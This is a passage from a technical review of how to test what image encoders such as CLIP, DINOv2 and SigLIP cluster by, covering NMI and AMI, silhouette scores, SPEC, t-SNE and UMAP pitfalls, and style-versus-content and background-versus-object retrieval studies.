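NMI has a bias that matters for this comparison. If the tester put each of the 100 pictures in a cluster of its own, the clusters would say nothing about which pictures belong together. But each cluster would identify its picture, and so its background. The mutual information would be 1 bit, the entropy of the clusters log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and the NMI 2/7.64 = 0.26, almost the same as for the two useful clusters. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) uses a case like this to show that NMI favours larger numbers of clusters, and names adjusted mutual information (AMI) as the best-known remedy. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) gives its formula as

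AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max I − E[I]),

where E[I] is the mutual information expected by chance for clusters and labels of the same sizes, and max I is an upper bound, such as the average of the two entropies. With one picture per cluster, every shuffle gives 1 bit, so the AMI is 0. The two useful clusters keep an AMI of about 0.27 for background.

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, compared algorithms that find communities in networks and found that this bias significantly affected which algorithm looked best. Correcting for chance is especially important when comparing a score for 65 object classes with a score for four domains, because the two scores have different chance levels.

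### Six feature extractors, two sets of labels

Thomas and Ghadiyaram computed NMI against both kinds of label for six networks. Two, DiT and Stable Diffusion 2.1 (SD-2.1), are diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise from pictures. Their embeddings come from an inner layer. The other four are MAE, CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50, a supervised network trained on ImageNet.

The answer varies considerably across three of the datasets. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of subject, such as dogs and guitars. TerraIncognita consists of camera-trap pictures from the work of Beery, Van Horn and Perona, where each camera location is a domain. OfficeHome has 65 kinds of everyday object in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

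| Network | PACS: domain | PACS: class | TerraIncognita: domain | TerraIncognita: class | OfficeHome: domain | OfficeHome: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| SD-2.1 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| MAE | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| CLIP | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DINOv2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
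| ResNet-50 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

On PACS, all six networks cluster images more by manner of depiction than by subject. NMI's bias is unlikely to explain this, since PACS has more classes than domains, which would tend to raise the class score. On OfficeHome, ResNet-50 does the opposite, scoring 0.59 for class and 0.08 for domain. The 65 classes may account for some of that gap, but the domains are also less distinct. Thomas and Ghadiyaram found that ordinary photographs looked similar to both product pictures and art. Any claim that a network tends to cluster by domain therefore has to specify the collection.

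CLIP's clusters on TerraIncognita oddly match neither the animals nor the camera locations. Thomas and Ghadiyaram suggest that captions emphasise context, so pictures of the same object need not form a tight cluster. That could explain a low class score, but the clusters would then probably follow the setting. Both scores would also be near zero if k-means put nearly all the pictures into one cluster, which could be checked from the cluster sizes. The comparison with DINOv2 and MAE is also not quite equal, because the CLIP embedding was the network's single summary vector, while the other two were averages over patches.

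Embeddings can encode the camera location even when domain NMI is low. A small classifier trained on 80% of the TerraIncognita embeddings identified the camera location of the remaining pictures with 99.83% accuracy for CLIP and 99.87% for DINOv2.

The scores also depend on the layer and on K. On VLCS, which combines four photographic datasets, SD-2.1 had a domain NMI of 0.26 in the layer used for the main comparison and 0.45 in a deeper one. On PACS, DiT separated sketches with light pencil strokes from sketches with dark ones. Splitting a domain in this way lowers NMI even though it mixes no domains. Four equal domains that each split cleanly into two equal clusters score 2 × 2/(3 + 2) = 0.8, not 1. Thomas and Ghadiyaram therefore recommend NMI for comparing networks, not as an absolute measure of how well domains separate.

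The researchers were looking for networks that cluster images by domain. When they gave a classifier the average DiT embedding of each image's cluster as an extra input, its accuracy on PACS domains it had not been trained on rose from 83.8% to 87.1%.

### The silhouette score

Clusters from k-means depend on K. The silhouette score avoids this choice by treating the labels themselves as the groups and comparing distances within and between them. For one picture, a is the average distance to the other pictures with its label, and b is the average distance to the pictures of the nearest other label. The score is

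s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

It ranges from −1 to 1. Values near 1 mean that the labels form well-separated groups, and values near 0 are usually taken to mean that the groups overlap. The tester averages s over all pictures, once for the semantic labels and once for the nuisance labels.

Suppose four pictures lie at the corners of a rectangle. Changing the animal moves a picture 4 units along one side, changing the background moves it 3 units along the other, and changing both moves it 5 units along the diagonal. If we group the pictures by animal, the cow on a beach has a = 3 and b = (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, so s = 0.33. If we group them by background, it has a = 4 and b = (3 + 5)/2 = 4, so s = 0. The other three pictures have the same scores by symmetry.

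A strong semantic factor can hide the effect of a nuisance factor on the score. Here the score is zero even though a straight line separates the beaches from the pastures perfectly and changing the background moves every picture by 3 units. The score is zero because the cow and the dog on the beach are far apart, which raises a.

Biologists who combine single-cell datasets often compute silhouettes once by cell type and once by batch, and interpret a low batch score as good mixing, as in *Probabilistic embedding, clustering, and alignment for integrating spatial transcriptomics data with PRECAST*. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used silhouettes to evaluate the removal of batch effects. They argue that the practice is unreliable because b is calculated from only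 the nearest other group.

For example, suppose that slides from hospitals A and B overlap completely, as do slides from C and D, but the two pairs are far apart. A slide from A is on average 1 away from other slides from A, 1 from slides from B, and 10 from slides from either C or D. Its nearest other group is B, so s = (1 − 1)/1 = 0, the value for perfect mixing, even though A is far from C and D. Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose averaging over all other groups instead. With equally large hospitals, b becomes (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7, and s rises to 6/7 ≈ 0.86. Their full version, BRAS, also replaces straight-line distance with cosine distance.

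They found the same failure in real data. In bone-marrow samples from two sites, the usual batch silhouette gave higher scores to embeddings with stronger batch effects, even though biologists had computed it separately for each cell type to prevent such mistakes. It ranked the embeddings in reverse order in an atlas of breast cells, and in the correct order but with nearly equal scores in an atlas of lung cells. BRAS and a version of LISI computed within cell types ranked the embeddings as expected in all these datasets. NMI was also reliable for checking whether cell types stayed separate, so its bias doesn't always make a ranking wrong.

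### Groups that one encoder forms and another does not

NMI and silhouettes can test only properties for which the tester already has labels. Spectral Pairwise Embedding Comparison (SPEC), which Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025) introduced in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, needs no labels. It finds groups of pictures that are close together in one encoder's embeddings but not in another's, and a person then looks at the pictures to see what they have in common. The procedure has four steps.

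1. Embed the same n pictures with both encoders.
2. For each encoder, make an n × n table of the similarity between every pair of pictures.
3. Subtract one table from the other and divide by n.
4. Find the eigenvectors of the result, and look at the pictures with the largest entries in each of the leading ones.

An eigenvector of a table is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when the table multiplies it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Here, the list has one entry per picture. Take a cow on a beach, a cow in a pasture, a dog on a beach and a dog in a pasture, in that order. Suppose encoder X gives similarity 1 to pictures of the same animal and 0 to all others, while encoder Y gives 1 to pictures with the same background and 0 to all others. Subtracting Y's similarity table from X's and dividing by 4 gives a table with the eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates cows from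 dogs and has eigenvalue 0.5. Another eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), separates beaches from pastures and has eigenvalue −0.5. The sign of an eigenvalue thus shows which encoder forms the groups more strongly, positive for X and negative for Y.

For 70,000 pictures, each table would have 4.9 billion entries. Jalali and colleagues show that a much smaller table has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Its size depends on the length of the vectors, not on the number of pictures.

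In a test of SPEC on pictures from ten ImageNet classes with text labels printed over them, the leading groups for CLIP shared the printed text, while those for DINOv2 shared the visual content. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had also found earlier that pairs which only CLIP placed close often shared written text. On ImageWoof, a set of dog pictures from ImageNet, DINOv2 grouped the dogs mainly by breed and CLIP by gesture or posture. One CLIP group consisted of standing dogs of different breeds.

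To check their SPEC groups, Jalali and colleagues ran k-means 50 times on each encoder's embeddings. The clusters agreed better with the groups for the encoder that was supposed to form them. For a group of black cats that DINOv2 formed more strongly than CLIP, they also compared the average embedding of four members with four other members and four random pictures. DINOv2 placed all four other members closest to the average, while CLIP placed some random pictures ahead of them.

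SPEC's results also depend on the number of random features, which controls how accurately it approximates the similarities. On the photograph collection MS-COCO, groups still contained inconsistent pictures with 3,000 features but not with 6,000. The standard setting in the experiments was 2,000, so the dog and text comparisons would be worth repeating with more. Because SPEC subtracts one encoder's similarities from the other's, it misses grouping by background when both encoders do it equally strongly. The same paper includes a training method, SPEC-align, that reduces the differences SPEC finds.

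### What a two-dimensional map keeps

Many papers show embeddings as a map with one dot per picture, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) classify both as methods designed to preserve neighbours. Some other methods are designed to preserve distances, and principal component analysis (PCA) preserves as much of the variance as possible.

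For each picture i, t-SNE converts the distances d to all other pictures into weights that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²).

Nearby pictures receive most of the weight. t-SNE chooses the width σᵢ separately for each picture so that every picture has the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. A picture that gave equal weight to 30 others and none to the rest would have a perplexity of 30. The method then averages the weights in both directions to get a value pᵢⱼ for each pair, computes similar values qᵢⱼ from the positions on the map, and moves the dots to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

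This sum is large when close neighbours end up far apart on the map. Pairs that were originally far apart have pᵢⱼ near zero, however great the distance, so the distance between two islands on the map is a poor measure of how different their pictures are. The sizes of islands are also unreliable, because σᵢ adapts to each picture's surroundings. A tight group and a loose one can have the same effective number of neighbours and cover similar areas.

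UMAP also starts from nearest neighbours. It links each picture to its neighbours in a graph. *SPreV* (2025) describes the next step as arranging the dots so that pictures close in the original space stay close on the map. The user sets the number of neighbours and how tightly dots may pack together. In both methods, using few neighbours tends to break the map into small islands and using many tends to merge them, so the number of islands alone does not show how many groups the embeddings contain.

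### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the reverse is not guaranteed, so a reader cannot infer well-separated groups in the data from islands on the map alone.

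They prove this by adding the same constant C to every squared distance. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The weights do not change, so t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps. Suppose there are two groups of pictures, with a distance of 1 between pictures in the same group and 2 between pictures in different groups. The silhouette is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104. The distances become 10.05 and 10.20, and the silhouette falls to about 0.015. All the pictures are now almost equally far apart, but the map can still show two clearly separated clusters.

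Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with measurements of 2,638 blood cells. They constructed an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters whose t-SNE map was practically indistinguishable from the original. UMAP also produced similar maps for the two datasets, although it placed the clusters differently. Adding a constant to all squared distances is equivalent to adding noise to each picture in a direction it shares with no other picture, and real data with many dimensions can contain a lot of noise of roughly this kind. Ignoring this noise can be useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, because t-SNE may then reveal real groups that the noise would obscure, but the map doesn't show how strong those groups are.

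When all distances are nearly equal, tiny changes can also produce very different maps. In one experiment on 200 points with distances within about 1% of each other, small adjustments gave very different t-SNE maps, and UMAP was similarly unstable. In another, t-SNE showed 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions as two clear islands, but adding a single point at the centre destroyed the pattern. The added point was the nearest neighbour of most others, an extreme case of a hub. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

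Maps can also hide unusual pictures. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom had committed fraud. PCA separated most of the fraudulent users from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them together. t-SNE could likewise place a few slides from a hospital with an unusual scanner inside a larger cluster. Testers looking for such outliers should use the distances between the original embeddings.

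### Checking a map before relying on it

Maps are still useful. De Bodt and colleagues compare them to a microscope or telescope, since maps can reveal duplicates, wrong labels or batch effects that nobody thought to look for. They regard such observations as hypotheses that need separate tests. They also note that clustering may distort data even more than maps do, because it forces every point into a distinct group.

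A simple first check is to colour the same map once by semantic label and once by each nuisance factor. A map coloured only by background could show beaches and pastures as separate groups, but not whether the animals within each group are mixed randomly or arranged by species. Thomas and Ghadiyaram's map of PACS in DiT, coloured by domain, has clearly separated groups, but only the class NMI of 0.08 shows that the network's clusters are largely unrelated to the subject. Colouring by both factors is just as useful when birds group first by background or tissue tiles by hospital.

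The tester should also repeat the map with several random seeds and settings, for example perplexities of 10, 30 and 100. t-SNE can stop at many different arrangements, so a gap that appears in only one of them is unreliable. Even a gap that appears in all of them may be exaggerated, because Bergam and colleagues proved that an impostor dataset can match the original's maps at every perplexity.

The tester therefore has to return to the full embeddings. If a map shows an island of beach pictures, the tester can take those pictures as anchors and compare how many cross-nuisance matches and same-nuisance distractors are among their neighbours in the full embeddings. These counts depend only on the order of the neighbours, which is the same in an impostor dataset as in the original. To measure the separation, the tester also needs a score that uses distances, such as CRoMa or a silhouette computed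 on the full embeddings. Both scores would be much lower for the impostor.

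## Style and manner of depiction

An image encoder might place a sketch of a dog near photographs of dogs, or near sketches of cats and horses. On PACS, clusters followed the manner of depiction more than the subject for all six networks that Thomas and Ghadiyaram tested, but on OfficeHome they followed the subject more for two of the six. Neighbour counts show which of the two matters more for an individual picture.

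### Style survives in the embedding

An encoder can place sketches near sketches only if its embeddings record style. In 2023, Rashtchian and colleagues showed that they do. They trained classifiers to tell 30 image alterations apart. They also tested whether a classifier could recognise style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture. They trained the classifier on six styles and tested it on seven others. It had to choose among ten categories of alteration, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. It recognised style transfer in the new styles 86% of the time with CLIP embeddings, 70% with ALIGN (another image-text encoder), 54% with SimCLR, 42% with a supervised encoder and 29% with MAE. With MAE, it often mistook repainted photographs for unaltered or blurred ones.

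The CLIP embeddings recorded style without losing content. A small network that predicted both the alteration and the object from these embeddings correctly named the object in 84.4% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, compared with 84.6% for a network that predicted only the object.

These results show that style can be decoded from the embeddings, but not that it affects which pictures are nearest neighbours. Later studies tested whether it does, and their results vary much more from one collection to another.

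### Same domain or same object

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, ran nearest-neighbour searches on several image collections. One of them, DomainNet, has 345 kinds of object in six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. The study mainly aimed to train networks that split an embedding into content and style, and most rows of its tables describe these networks. The table below includes only the unmodified encoders. Each number is the percentage of pictures whose nearest neighbour has the same label.

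| Encoder | DomainNet: domain | DomainNet: object | Generated pictures: style | Generated pictures: content | WikiArt: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 | 58.9 | 68.1 |
| DINOv2 | 81.9 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 70.2 | 51.6 |
| ALIGN | 88.2 | 60.5 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 59.5 |

On DomainNet, the nearest neighbour shares the domain more often than the object for all three encoders. The difference is 22.2 percentage points for CLIP, 20.9 for DINOv2 and 27.7 for ALIGN. Neighbours that share both (SS) count towards both percentages, so if the percentages come from the same searches, the difference equals the share of neighbours showing a different object in the same domain (OS) minus the share showing the same object in another domain (SO). The first result of a CLIP search on DomainNet is then more often OS, at least 22.2% of the time, than SO, at most 13.4% of the time, since only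 13.4% of CLIP's nearest neighbours come from another domain.

This does not prove that a typical sketch of a dog lies closer to a sketch of a cat than to a photograph of a dog. A sketch of a dog has far more OS than SO candidates, because there are 344 other kinds of object but only five other domains. If every combination has the same number of pictures, the ratio is 69 to 1, and SO neighbours would make up only 1.4% of the SO and OS neighbours returned by an encoder with no information. The percentages for CLIP are compatible with any value of that share from 0% to 27%. A direct comparison would draw the same number of dog photographs and cat sketches for each anchor, as Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did with banks of equal size.

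Chance levels also make it less clear that the domain matters more. If all groups were the same size, a random neighbour would share the domain 17% of the time and the object 0.3% of the time. (*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) gives 20% for the domain, which would fit five domains, not six.) CLIP's neighbours share the object more than 200 times as often as chance would predict, and the domain about five times as often. Both properties clearly affect distance, but the percentages cannot show which would have more effect if equal numbers of candidates shared the object and the domain.

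### When content comes first

The generated pictures in the table show the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues used an image generator to redraw photographs in 51 styles, such as cubism and drip painting, and tested the encoders on 3,000 contents. For DINOv2, the nearest neighbour shared the content 70.2% of the time and the style 27.4% of the time, so SO neighbours outnumbered OS neighbours by 42.8 percentage points. The difference was 29.7 points for ALIGN and 19.3 for CLIP.

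Unequal numbers of candidates cannot explain the reversal, because the ratio of OS to SO candidates is close to that on DomainNet. Each picture has about 60 times as many OS as SO candidates, since there are 2,999 other contents and 50 other styles.

A more likely reason is that "same content" means different things in the two sets of images. The generator followed a scribbled outline of the original photograph, so versions of a scene in different styles share a layout as well as a subject. In DomainNet, a sketch and a photograph of a dog usually show different dogs in different poses. An encoder that is sensitive to outlines would therefore find more content matches among the generated pictures than in DomainNet.

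CLIP's embeddings also contain more information about style than these neighbours suggest. When Li and colleagues compared each generated picture with written descriptions of the styles, CLIP's closest description was correct 68.4% of the time, while the nearest picture had the right style only 39.6% of the time. A description of a style leaves out the subject, so the subject affects the match less. Real art may be harder to match with words. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), the best of several CLIP models ranked the correct style first for 45.7% of pictures and among the top five for 83.1%.

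### The artist behind the style

On WikiArt, a large online art collection, CLIP finds more matches than DINOv2 (68.1% against 51.6%), but DINOv2 finds more on ImageNet objects (76.3% against 70.1%). DINOv2 does not seem to be generally worse at surface appearance, because all three encoders scored between 74.7% and 75.8% on a collection of 47 textures.

It is less clear what counts as a style match. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, which introduced the retrieval test that later work follows, gives a chance level of 0.09% for WikiArt, or about 1 in 1,100. WikiArt has only 27 style labels, so a random neighbour would share the picture's style at least 1 time in 27. The 0.09% figure fits a test in which the neighbour must be by the same artist. *SCFlow* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group as Li and colleagues, follows that test and splits the pictures by artist label.

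Li and colleagues do not specify whether their own WikiArt labels are artists or movements. CLIP scored 59.4% in the earlier paper, *SCFlow*, and 68.1% in the new study. CSD, a version of CLIP retrained to recognise style, was ahead of CLIP in *SCFlow*, at 64.6%, but slightly behind it in the new study. The WikiArt column therefore supports a comparison between the three encoders, but it is weak evidence that any of them recognises artistic movements.

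In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) directly tested how much artist identity contributes to apparent knowledge of style. The dataset has 320 paintings from four movements, with eight artists per movement and ten works per artist. Ashton embedded each painting with CLIP and predicted its movement by majority vote among its five nearest neighbours. The predictions were correct for 86.9% of the paintings, compared with 25% for guessing.

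In this test, every painting by Dalí has nine other Dalís among its possible neighbours. If three of them are among the nearest five, the painting is labelled Surrealism, even if its embedding does not resemble those of other Surrealists. This could not happen for a painter who is missing from the collection. Ashton therefore repeated the test with all other works by the same artist removed, the same precaution as removing tiles from the anchor's slide in pathology. Accuracy fell to 76.6%.

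| Movement | Correct with the artist's other works | Correct without them | Artist identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionism | 97.5% | 85.0% | 71.3% |
| Cubism | 85.0% | 80.0% | 23.8% |
| Impressionism | 93.8% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Surrealism | 71.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| All four | 86.9% | 76.6% | 46.6% |

For the last column, Ashton used the same five-neighbour method to predict the artist, with the artist's other works available. It was right 46.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for guessing among 32 artists, which shows that the artist strongly influences which paintings are neighbours. Cubists were the hardest to tell apart, but their movement was still recognisable when the artist's other works were excluded, which suggests that Cubist paintings share visual features across artists. Surrealists were easier to identify individually, but the method assigned almost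 half their paintings to the wrong movement when the artist's other works were excluded.

Across the 32 artists, there was almost no correlation between how recognisable an artist was and how well the movement could be predicted (r = 0.06). CLIP's neighbours gave the right artist for 90% of the paintings by Gorky, an Abstract Expressionist, but the right movement for only 20% after the removal. Pollock, Rothko and Newman also have distinctive styles, yet all their paintings still received the right movement label. Masson, a Surrealist, scored poorly on both tests.

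The removal also lowers the average share of possible neighbours from a painting's own movement, from 79 of 319 (24.8%) to 70 of 310 (22.6%). Removing nine random paintings by other artists of the same movement instead would show how much this matters. The effect is probably small, because every movement loses the same number of candidates, yet Surrealism falls by 20 percentage points and Impressionism by less than 4.

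Even 76.6% may overstate how well the embeddings capture style, since the movements also differ in subject. A classifier might separate Impressionist landscapes from Cubist still lifes partly by subject. Ashton acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that one artist can change a movement's score by up to 12.5 points in such a small dataset. To isolate style, a tester would need paintings of similar subjects from each movement.

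Surrealism also had the lowest score with a larger CLIP model (63.8%), DINOv2 (37.5%) and a supervised ResNet-50 (50.0%). DINOv2 was trained without text, so captions cannot be the only cause. Ashton suggests that Surrealists shared an idea, depicting dreams and odd juxtapositions, more than a look. If so, recognising the artist may be a large part of recognising the style, and the drop reflects the movement as much as the encoder. Whether to remove the artist's other works from the test depends on the use. A museum searching its own collection for similar paintings may want more by the same artist, but someone classifying the work of unknown painters needs a test with those other works removed.

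### Style that a search misses and a probe recovers

The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* found a much larger gap between searches and trained probes. In late layers of five encoders, including CLIP, DINOv3 and MAE, the nearest neighbour had the same style less than 1% of the time, while a trained linear probe identified the style about 88% of the time. The study consists of web pages that accompany a poster, apparently without a paper, so its results deserve less weight despite the exact numbers.

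University of Toronto's *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing* describes the data as a million pictures, which the researchers made by repainting each of 1,000 photographs of objects in the style of each of 1,000 paintings. The pages do not give a chance level, but each painting seems to count as a separate style. With equal groups, a random neighbour would then share the style 0.1% of the time, or 0.5% if the test used only the 200 styles that the researchers kept out of training. A result "under 1%" could therefore be close to chance or several times higher. It is not directly comparable with DINOv2's 27.4% on the generated pictures, where 51 styles give a chance level of about 2%.

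The photographs may also have made style matches unusually hard to find. Repainting changes colours and textures but largely keeps outlines, and each photograph appears in up to 1,000 versions. Unless the researchers excluded other versions of the same photograph, these could easily rank first in nearly every list of neighbours. The result would then show that sharing a photograph brings images closer than sharing a painting does, but not whether two different dogs in different styles are closer than a dog and a cat in the same style.

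The probe is a linear map that converts the 768 numbers of an embedding into 256 new ones. It is trained so that pictures with the same style have a high cosine similarity and other pairs have a low one. A linear map can reweight and combine the original numbers but cannot add information about a picture, so style was decodable from the original embeddings even though it hardly affected which picture was the nearest neighbour.

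The probe did not fully remove content. In larger probes and deeper layers, a growing share of the wrong neighbours showed the same kind of object as the anchor. *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* also found that encoders strongly preserve style while progressively strengthening content, which is consistent with a probe recovering style that the search misses.

### From photographs to drawings

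A line drawing removes more of a photograph's detail than repainting does. *Visual abstraction and neural representations*, from the University of Toronto, turned 475 photographs of scenes into line drawings in ten steps. For the most abstract drawings, the nearest neighbour had the right scene category 97.9% of the time with DINOv3, 93.5% with SigLIP, 60.8% with a supervised encoder and 25.5% with MAE. It showed the same individual scene 59.8% of the time with DINOv3 and 0.4% with MAE.

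These differences are large, but their meaning depends on which pictures the search included, and the page does not include this information. If each drawing was compared only with other drawings, DINOv3 could have reached 97.9% without placing any drawing near a photograph. If the search included the next step in the series, the nearest neighbour could be an almost identical picture of the same scene.

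*An Exploratory Study on Abstract Images and Visual Representations Learned from Them* (2025) compared photographs with versions built from simple geometric shapes. In a UMAP plot of DINOv2 embeddings, versions with 10 or 30 shapes formed clusters far from the photographs, while versions with 500 to 1,000 shapes largely overlapped the photographs. Reducing a photograph to ten shapes removes much of its content as well as its photographic style, so the separation could reflect either loss. Distances in a UMAP plot also only roughly match distances between the embeddings.

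### Captions or training data

CLIP and DINO do not differ only because of the number of pictures they learned from, although published CLIP models have usually learned from far more. Liu and colleagues trained both on the same 10 million pictures, and the two models still placed different pictures close together. Linear classifiers using CLIP embeddings were better at identifying car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%), while those using DINO embeddings were slightly better at identifying flowers (80.7% against 78.7%).

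Liu and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between images in two small sets. In the first, where each image contained a different letter or digit, the average was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO. In the second, which contained simple patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.497 for CLIP and 0.478 for DINO. They conclude that CLIP separates symbols better, while DINO is more sensitive to visual structure.

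The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Encoders can use different ranges of cosine similarity, so a lower average alone does not show better separation. Suppose two images of the letter A in different fonts had a similarity of 0.95 in DINO and 0.72 in CLIP. DINO would then separate A from other letters by 0.95 − 0.877 = 0.073, and CLIP by only 0.007. The test has no pairs of the same letter, so it cannot rule this out. The difference for patterns is only 0.019, so another choice of patterns might reverse it.

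The results of Liu and colleagues also appear to conflict with those of Li and colleagues. In Liu and colleagues' controlled comparison, pairs that only DINO placed close together often shared colours and style. Li and colleagues compared published encoders and found more style matches with CLIP than with DINOv2, both on WikiArt and on the generated pictures. "Style" may mean different things in the two studies, since two pictures can share a colour scheme without belonging to the same artistic style. Liu and colleagues also selected pairs on which the encoders disagreed strongly, while Li and colleagues counted neighbours for every query. In addition, DINOv2 differs from the small DINO model in training method and data.

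Captions are a plausible reason for CLIP's higher scores on art, because they often name an artist or a style. But unlike CLIP, DINO also learns by matching crops, so the controlled comparison does not isolate the effect of language. It also keeps the training pictures the same, whereas published encoders may differ in how many of the tested styles they saw in training. To measure the effect of data, researchers would need to train the same kind of encoder on collections with more and less art, then repeat the neighbour counts with each artist's other works removed.

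## Background and object identity

An artist or an image generator can depict one subject in many styles, so testers can find or make pictures in which style and subject vary independently. In ordinary photographs, an animal and its background rarely vary independently, so testers cannot use most of them to tell whether an encoder followed the animal or the background.

Image classifiers can sometimes identify an object from its background alone. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the main object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gap with matching scenery and ran image classifiers on the results. Six representative models identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, out of a thousand classes. About a quarter of their incorrect predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one. An image's nearest neighbours would therefore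 sometimes show the same kind of object even if the encoder responded only to backgrounds, and often the same kind of background even if it responded only to objects.

Rare photographs, such as one of a cow on a beach, help separate the effects of object and background, but they may differ from typical ones in other ways. The photographer may have stood further away, or the animal may be lying down. If such a picture has the wrong nearest neighbours, the beach is one of several possible causes. Researchers therefore make pictures in which they control the background.

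### Making pictures that separate object and place

The simplest method is to cut an object out of one photograph and paste it onto another. Every object can then appear on every background, so the tester can make as many cross-nuisance matches (SO) and same-nuisance distractors (OS) as needed. Bersch and colleagues have 12,321 cut-out objects and 1,137 empty backgrounds, enough for about 14 million combinations. But pasting leaves visible edges, mismatched lighting and objects of implausible size. Composites should therefore be compared with other composites, because pasting may account for part of any difference between a composite and the original photograph.

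Another method is inpainting, in which an image generator repaints only a marked region of a picture. For example, it can replace a cow on a beach with a different cow and leave the beach unchanged. The backgrounds of the two pictures are then identical in every pixel, unlike those of two separate photographs of the same beach.

Rendering gives the most control because the tester can place a three-dimensional model of an object in a scene and choose the camera position, lighting and surroundings separately. But rendered pictures may not resemble the encoder's training photographs. SynCD, a published dataset, compromises by taking each object's shape from a three-dimensional model and using an image generator to produce up to three views of the object in different places.

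### The same background with a different object

*NearID* (Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) combines SynCD with inpainting to test whether encoders recognise individual objects. The semantic label is the identity of a particular object, such as a certain coffee cup, rather than its class. This matters because developers of image generators often use the cosine similarity of CLIP or DINO embeddings to check whether an edited picture still shows the same object.

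The dataset used by Cvejic and colleagues contains 19,386 objects, each shown in two or three pictures with different backgrounds. Several image generators replaced the object in these pictures with a similar one and kept the exact background. The researchers call the 316,505 resulting images near-identity distractors. They set aside 500 objects for testing.

Each comparison takes one picture as the anchor, pᵢ. The SO candidate pⱼ shows the same object in another place, and the OS candidate nᵢ shows a different object in the anchor's place. The margin is

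δ = cos(pᵢ, pⱼ) − cos(pᵢ, nᵢ).

The margin is positive if the anchor is closer to the same object elsewhere than to the distractor. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons with a positive margin. The sample success rate is stricter, since an object passes only if all its margins are positive. An object with two pictures has two margins, one from each picture, and an object with three pictures has six. For one seashell, SigLIP 2 gave a similarity of 0.79 to the same shell in another place and 0.97 to the distractor, a different shell in the original place. The margin is −0.18, so the shell fails.

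The unmodified encoders had the following scores, first with whole pictures and then with the background removed from every picture.

| Encoder | Pairwise accuracy, whole picture | Sample success rate, whole picture | Pairwise accuracy, background removed | Sample success rate, background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.9% | 10.3% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| DINOv2 | 34.6% | 20.4% | 77.4% | 63.7% |
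| SigLIP 2 | 48.8% | 30.7% | 80.5% | 64.7% |

An encoder with no information about object or background would have a pairwise accuracy of 50%, because either candidate would be equally likely to be closer to the anchor. CLIP scored far below this. In almost four out of five comparisons, it placed a different object with the same background closer to the anchor than the same object with another background. DINOv2 also did this in most comparisons, though less often than CLIP. SigLIP 2 scored close to 50%.

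The sample success rate has a lower chance level. If the similarities were independent random numbers, an object with two pictures would pass one time in three, because the similarity between its two pictures would have to be the largest of three numbers. An object with three pictures would pass one time in 15. For the dataset's mix of two-picture and three-picture objects, the chance level is about 24%. SigLIP 2's 30.7% is slightly above this, while CLIP's 10.3% is well below. The abstract describes the success rates of existing encoders as being "as low as 30.7%", but that is the highest of the three rates.

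The best evidence that the background caused most of these failures is that removing it raises pairwise accuracy by about 51 percentage points for CLIP, 43 for DINOv2 and 32 for SigLIP 2. The two views of an object also differ in angle, and the distractor probably occupies the same part of the picture as the object it replaced. Removing the background changes neither of these, so they may explain some of the comparisons that the encoders still get wrong.

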